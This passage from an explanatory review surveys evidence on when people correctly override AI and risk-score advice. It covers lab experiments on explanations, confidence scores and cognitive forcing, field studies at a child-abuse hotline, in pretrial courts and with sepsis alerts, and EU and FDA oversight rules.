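Anyone can see when a path through a maze hits a wall, but not everyone can spot an error in a medical decision. The maze experiments show that people respond to effort and reward when an explanation gives them a reliable way to check the answer, but they don't show how often explanations in real work provide one.

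### Scores, alternatives and counterfactuals as checks

A confidence score can help people judge which answers are most worth checking. With 50 cents at stake, a check is worth 1 cent when a well-calibrated score is 98% and 20 cents when it is 60%. But the score doesn't verify the answer, so this helps only people who have another way to check. Pharmacists with a doubtful match could look again at the pill and the reference picture. The online workers who guessed strangers' incomes had nothing more to look at, which may be one reason scores did not make their decisions more accurate.

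Alternatives can make an answer easier to check by reducing the number of answers to consider. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. A drawn route to the recommended exit hardly helps, because another exit might be nearer. They predict that people would do well if they saw the shortest route to each exit, but they haven't tested this. People can see that each route is legal but not that it is the shortest, so if the AI missed a shortcut to the second exit, comparing the three drawings could lead to the wrong answer.

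Lists of diagnoses have the same weakness when the model that made the recommendation also writes the case for each alternative. An independent source removes that weakness, as the evidence documents did in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. A table of results would likewise have settled the baseball claim that ChatGPT argued both for and against.

A counterfactual explanation is easy to verify, but verifying it only confirms how the model behaves, not whether the model is right about the patient. The explanation helps by making it easier to find the right thing to check, such as the lactate reading on which a sepsis alarm depends.

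Fok and Weld expect explanations of any kind to help less when the outcome partly depends on chance, as reoffending does. Their theory would predict the weak results for counterfactuals in the experiments about defendants.

### Three routes to an override

People also override models without being able to verify anything, on the strength of what they already believe. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes or guessed people's professions from short biographies. They describe three ways in which participants came to reject a prediction:

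1. **A strong opinion about the answer.** One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn well, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
2. **An objection to the reasoning.** Participants looked at what the explanation treated as important and decided that it was wrong, for example because it gave too little weight to age.
3. **A sign that the model is unreliable here.** Some noticed that the model had made mistakes on similar cases, or that the evidence pointed in both directions.

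None of these routes guarantees that overriding is correct. Some participants rejected right predictions because they disagreed with the weight of a single feature.

Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction. For half the cases they saw a feature-importance explanation, and for the other half they saw two similar past cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was wrong in 6 of the 16. These percentages combine both tasks and come from the study's counts.

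| Help | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 44% |
| Prediction and feature importance | 88% | 21% |
| Prediction and two similar cases | 88% | 44% |

Showing people feature importance improved their performance when the model was right and worsened it when the model was wrong. Showing them similar cases helped as much when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. On the two-option income task, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0 with similar cases and 0.2 with feature importance.

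Most of the advantage came through the third route. In 23 decisions, the model had been wrong about both of the similar cases. Its new prediction was also wrong in all 23, and people gave the right answer in 20 of them. In the other 55 decisions with a wrong prediction, people were right only 25% of the time, hardly better than with feature importance. The similar cases worked largely as a case-by-case warning about the model's reliability, as a good confidence score should. The warning was unusually accurate, and with more cases it would surely have appeared beside some right predictions too.

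Feature importance also seems to have weakened the first route. When the model was wrong, people gave up a correct answer they had reached on their own 58% of the time with feature importance and 37% with similar cases. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less". Chen and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and their participants were mostly researchers and engineers with machine learning experience, so the size of the effects is very uncertain.

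### Deciding before the advice appears

If people are better at rejecting wrong advice when they have a strong opinion of their own, designers could make them form one before they see the advice. This is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick, automatic decisions so that people think more carefully. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis.

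*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. People looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In one forcing design, people answered first and could then revise their answer. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a confidence score whenever the AI was uncertain.

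| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong, yet overall accuracy barely changed. For these figures to fit together, people must have been right about 72% of the time when correct advice appeared at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. At those rates, if both kinds of error are equally bad, forcing does more harm than good when the AI is wrong in fewer than about one case in five.

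Deciding first did not do significantly better than waiting or clicking. The confidence score made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone. That result is a little discouraging, because this version of a score may be easier to use than a number on every case, since seeing it at all is a warning.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). People trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that people who reported less trust in a system and less desire to use it tended to do better when its advice was wrong. Later summaries sometimes overstate the drawbacks for users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs as frustrating and cumbersome to users, although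 Buçinca and colleagues asked about complexity and difficulty, not frustration.

On the complete task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their accuracy with wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. On the choice of ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts.

Later results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgments, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution, and even less when they saw all of it. This second result fits the cost-benefit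 account better than the idea that effort itself protects people, because a complete solution makes people work less but is easier to check.

Xu and colleagues also tested the order of decisions in their dermatology study. Half of the participants diagnosed each image before they saw the advice. The others saw the advice immediately, then reconsidered after the software hid it. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for laypeople and 2 points for physicians, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

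More people counted as deferential when the advice came first. The share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among laypeople, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians given written explanations. This suggests that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis first, but it is not the clear evidence Xu and colleagues call it, because the measure is flawed and accuracy did not change.

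### Learning from patients who contradict the model

Even without a good explanation, a doctor might learn from experience when to override a model. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice that a model is wrong when their patients' results contradict it. The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

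The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
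|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians believed the AI's labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or who had a better opinion of AI in general, were not significantly more likely to treat according to its labels. The researchers did not measure these attitudes in the second experiment.

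Following the advice also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. Chance differences in recovery could also have misled individual physicians, but these differences would favour each label equally often, so they can't explain why the average ratings differed by about 20 points in the same direction.

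Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI had been tested, and they are trained to trust established classifications. That is a fair defence of their first few decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which were supposed to reflect 60 results. The experiments included no explanations, so they don't show whether a confidence score or a counterfactual would have made the physicians more suspicious.

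Feedback worked much better in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where people learned the correct answer after each conversation with an assistant. This may be because a correct answer shows directly whether the advice was right. A patient's recovery is harder to interpret because the patient might have recovered anyway. To find the error, the physicians had to compare four recovery rates, for treated and untreated patients under each label. Most medical feedback is similarly hard to interpret.

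### Rated usefulness and actual influence

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a feature-importance explanation.

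| Information | Average shift in fluid dose, compared with no advice |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour |
| AI suggestion | 90 ml per hour |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 ml per hour |

The AI's suggestions changed the prescriptions, and adding the explanation made no further difference. The same was true for the other drug. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and some commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely.

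Nagendran and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt self-reports as a measure of explanations. The doubt is justified if the aim is to predict how much an explanation will influence doctors. But a doctor could find an explanation useful because it showed that a suggested dose was unwise, and so follow the suggestion less. The study can't identify such cases, because sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose for judging either the AI or the doctors. The displays also gave no confidence score or range of acceptable doses. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that including these might have made doctors more willing to follow the advice.

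## Overrides in hospitals, courts and child welfare

The doctors in Nagendran's study prescribed for patients on a screen, so bad choices harmed nobody. People who use a model at work often have less time and must answer for the result. Field studies show whether they override wrong advice under these conditions, but provide much less evidence about the effect of explanations. The child-welfare systems displayed only a score, and none of the studies compared the same system with and without an explanation.

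### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. The screener sees a single score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

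A technical fault then produced wrong scores for some families, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of the recorded values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, which would have been unethical to run deliberately. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score shown on screen.

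Screeners sent an investigator in 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but in only 57% of those that had the label because of the fault. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When a score was too high but still below the top band, they did not correct for the error as clearly.

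The screeners were well placed to notice these errors. They knew what the caller had reported, and they could open the county's records on the family's earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history and much else, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Like the clinician who sees a false lactate reading in the sepsis example, they had separate grounds to doubt an input. A model that draws the wrong conclusion from correct data would be much harder to catch.

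Here, too, a "wrong" score is only one that differed from what the model should have produced, and even the correct score may have been a poor guide to the child's safety. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what investigators did next. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. That supports the screeners' judgment, although investigators may have relied on the same family history as the model.

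It is less clear how much the screeners used the score. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate for families who should have had the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, which suggests that the tool influenced decisions. But the rate for those families was about the same whatever score the screen displayed, and if the displayed score made no difference, it can't explain the rise. Perhaps too few of those families had very low displayed scores for a difference to show.

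De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or hurt. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the zeros, or screeners might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. The second possibility is a concern because people in Warren's fact-checking experiment opened fewer documents when they had an explanation.

### A score that improved decisions without dictating them

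A randomized trial in Colorado gives better evidence on whether this kind of score helps children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who decide together which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

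Children from families in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This is encouraging, but a result so close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance needs a second trial.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score, as they investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. The model summarised the family's history but had no information about the new allegation, which the team had just read. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to talk more about changes in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, but they could not test this directly because the law did not allow an algorithm to decide.

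Workers knew what kinds of data the model used, but saw no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The teams seem to have ignored this probability and discussed only the score from 1 to 20, so people may also ignore a probability added to other displays.

The trial can't supply rates of overreliance or underreliance, because a risk score without a recommendation gives people nothing definite to follow or override.

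### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

American pretrial courts offer a clearer case because the Public Safety Assessment, the points system Yacoby's eight judges used, comes with a recommendation. Local rules convert its risk scores into advice to release the defendant or set conditions such as cash bail. The judge's report also lists the nine facts behind the scores and the events in the criminal record that those facts come from, but neither trial tested what these details added.

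Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received the report in randomly selected cases. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases. The percentages in this table come from the case counts and shares in the two papers.

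| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise, report withheld | Judge decided otherwise, report provided |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: release without bail | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County: cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah: release without bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah: something stricter | 15% | 16% |

Only the right-hand column contains overrides, since in the other column the judge never saw the recommendation. The two columns are similar, so judges would probably have made most of the same decisions anyway. In Dane County the judge mainly rejected advice to impose bail, while in Utah judges mainly rejected advice to release. The scores work the same way in both places, so local rules and views about bail must account for much of this difference. A court cannot tell from its override rate alone whether its judges noticed any errors.

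Measuring whether the overrides were correct is difficult, because nobody can observe how a defendant on cash bail would have behaved if released unconditionally. Randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees a report solves part of the problem. Suppose 60 of 100 defendants are released and stay out of trouble when the judge has no report, and 64 of 100 when the judge has one. The number who would stay out of trouble if released is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups, so judges with the report imposed unnecessary bail on four fewer people.

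With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the report was available. The report also did not make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override, whether the system recommended bail or release.

Following every recommendation would not have improved decisions, because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. For missed court dates, the judge without the report does better than the system alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For new violent crime, the judge does better even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad. The judge was therefore right to depart from the system fairly often, but did not need the system's help to do so.

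### When the decision hardly changes the outcome

The final results from Dane County agree with the interim ones. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. For defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, officials granted release without bail in 45% of cases with the report and 58% without it. New arrest rates were almost identical (28% with, 27% without), and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

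Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly, and bail seemed to deter few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay a small amount, and that bail made no difference to whether the other 95% misbehaved. Even a judge who recognised every wrong score could have prevented few offences through bail, but could still have spared many people the cost.

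This shows that risk scores lack information that better explanations would not supply. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released, and bail would lower the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second one's unchanged. They have the same score, but the judge has a reason to set bail only for the first. A counterfactual explanation describes how a different criminal record would have changed the score, but the judge needs to know how a different decision would change what the defendant does. Imai and colleagues propose scores that take both possible decisions into account, but have not built one for courts to use.

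### Overrides that reflect other aims

Judges may also override a risk score because they have aims other than minimizing reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in sentencing and found that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had other aims. A judge might, for example, see a defendant's youth as a reason for mercy even if young people reoffend more often. Stating the model's confidence would not prevent such an override, because the judge is not trying to correct an error in the score.

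Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, according to an earlier abstract of the study in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). But imprisonment did not fall overall, although reducing it was the policy's explicit purpose, and Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety.

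Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap after the scores were introduced. They also cite a study from Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Screeners at the Allegheny hotline showed the reverse pattern, correcting low scores better than high ones. In both places, people seem to have caught errors mainly when following the advice risked an outcome they already worried about.

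### A sepsis alert that can abstain

Hospitals have adopted some of the ideas from earlier experiments, but not in a form that isolates their effects. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, uses conformal prediction to detect patients who are too unlike its training data, and marks these cases as indeterminate instead of making a prediction (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). This use of uncertainty mainly prevents unreliable alarms. When an alarm does appear, the nurse sees that the patient is at risk, along with a feature-importance explanation showing which inputs contributed most.

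*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis treated before and after two emergency departments introduced the alert in December 2022, 6,217 in all. In the five months afterwards, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% a statistical model predicted from earlier trends. The result is promising but weaker than one from a randomized trial, because staff training and greater attention to sepsis may explain part of it. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths.

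Nurses could answer an alert by saying that they suspected no infection, that treatment was in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. They chose to notify a doctor for about 55% of alerts and left only 5.9% unanswered. In earlier work in the same setting, about 20% of alerts were correct. If that also held in the two departments, at least 35 of every 100 alerts led a nurse to contact a doctor about a patient who did not have sepsis. That may be worthwhile when a missed case can be fatal. But Boussina and colleagues did not study patients without sepsis, so any harm from those calls, including needless antibiotics, is unknown.

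When a patient did have sepsis, a nurse who chose "no infection suspected" was overriding a correct alert. The study's estimates imply that a typical 80-year-old man would get antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse chose that answer, and 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a doctor. The override may not have caused all of the delay, since patients with less obvious symptoms would probably have waited longer anyway.

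A direct test would show some nurses the same alert along with its uncertainty, alternative diagnoses or the readings that would cancel it, and would record both overrides and deaths. COMPOSER's evaluation did not vary the display, and the only evidence on SepsisLab is clinicians' opinions.

### Why a high override rate may mean bad alerts

Hospitals often track how many alerts staff dismiss, a number that is easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose two clinicians each receive the same 100 alerts, 20 of which are right.

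| Clinician | Right alerts overridden | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every wrong alert | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% |
| Dismisses four in five at random | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 80% |

The first clinician can tell every right alert from a wrong one and the second can't tell them apart at all, but they override alerts at the same rate. If the hospital improved the model until half its alerts were right, the first clinician's rate would fall to 50% with no change in skill. An 80% override rate is a fairly good sign that something is wrong with the alerts, but it is little evidence of how well clinicians judge them.

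*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, lists other innocent reasons for overriding alerts, such as duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing. Some alerts are wrong because of how they were designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asks doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It appears if a doctor opens the task before the pharmacists have finished their part. Doctors are right to dismiss it, but doing so doesn't show any special judgment.

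A low override rate can also be misleading, because clinicians may accept an alert without changing what they do. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study in which clinicians rated 362 sepsis alerts. 30% of the nurses and 9% of the doctors and other providers reported that an alert had changed what they did. Some of the others may already have been treating the patient.

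Even a correct override can do harm if it stops later alerts. After a nurse chose "no infection suspected", COMPOSER sent no further alert about that patient for eight hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined how such pauses affect a widely used model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. With pauses included, the model scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and pausing alerts after them also blocked alerts that would have come closer to when they were needed.

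To judge overrides, a hospital therefore has to find out which alerts were right, including those that staff dismissed. It also has to record the reason for each override and what happened to the patient. Researchers in the pharmacist trial could score every decision because they knew what was in each bottle, but a hospital may never learn whether a patient who received early antibiotics would have developed sepsis without them.

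### What European and American rules ask for

The EU's AI Act and current US guidance on clinical software both address automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but in different ways. Neither requires a confidence score, a list of alternatives or a counterfactual explanation.

The AI Act's human oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text as amended in 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

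The article thus ensures that people can override a system but sets no standard for doing so well. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but names none, so a developer could offer a confidence score or a counterfactual as part of complying. Its most specific safeguard requires two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

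A duty to keep people aware of a bias may also achieve little. The radiologists and physicians in earlier experiments could have known about automation bias and still been unable to tell which advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for putting this duty on providers and for doing too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also argues that the Act will be hard to enforce.

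These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first considers whether software counts as a medical device and so falls under its oversight. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemptions in the law. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for health professionals is exempt only if it meets four criteria. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

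To meet that criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's method, data and test results. It also recommends showing what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The Allegheny screeners lacked a similar warning. A marker beside an unexpected lactate reading could prompt a clinician to repeat the test, even if the software didn't calculate what would cancel the alarm. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways.

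Another criterion gives developers some reason to offer alternatives, because software can qualify for the exemption if it lists diagnoses or treatments but not if it issues a specific directive. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But a list can qualify without evidence that it helps doctors reject a wrong first choice, and the five-item lists in Spitzer's experiment did not seem to help them do that.

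Many of the systems in these experiments could not qualify for the exemption. Software that analyses medical images remains a device, however well it explains its output. Software for urgent decisions also remains a device, because the FDA considers that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, so a sepsis alarm that looks four hours ahead would presumably be a device too. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.
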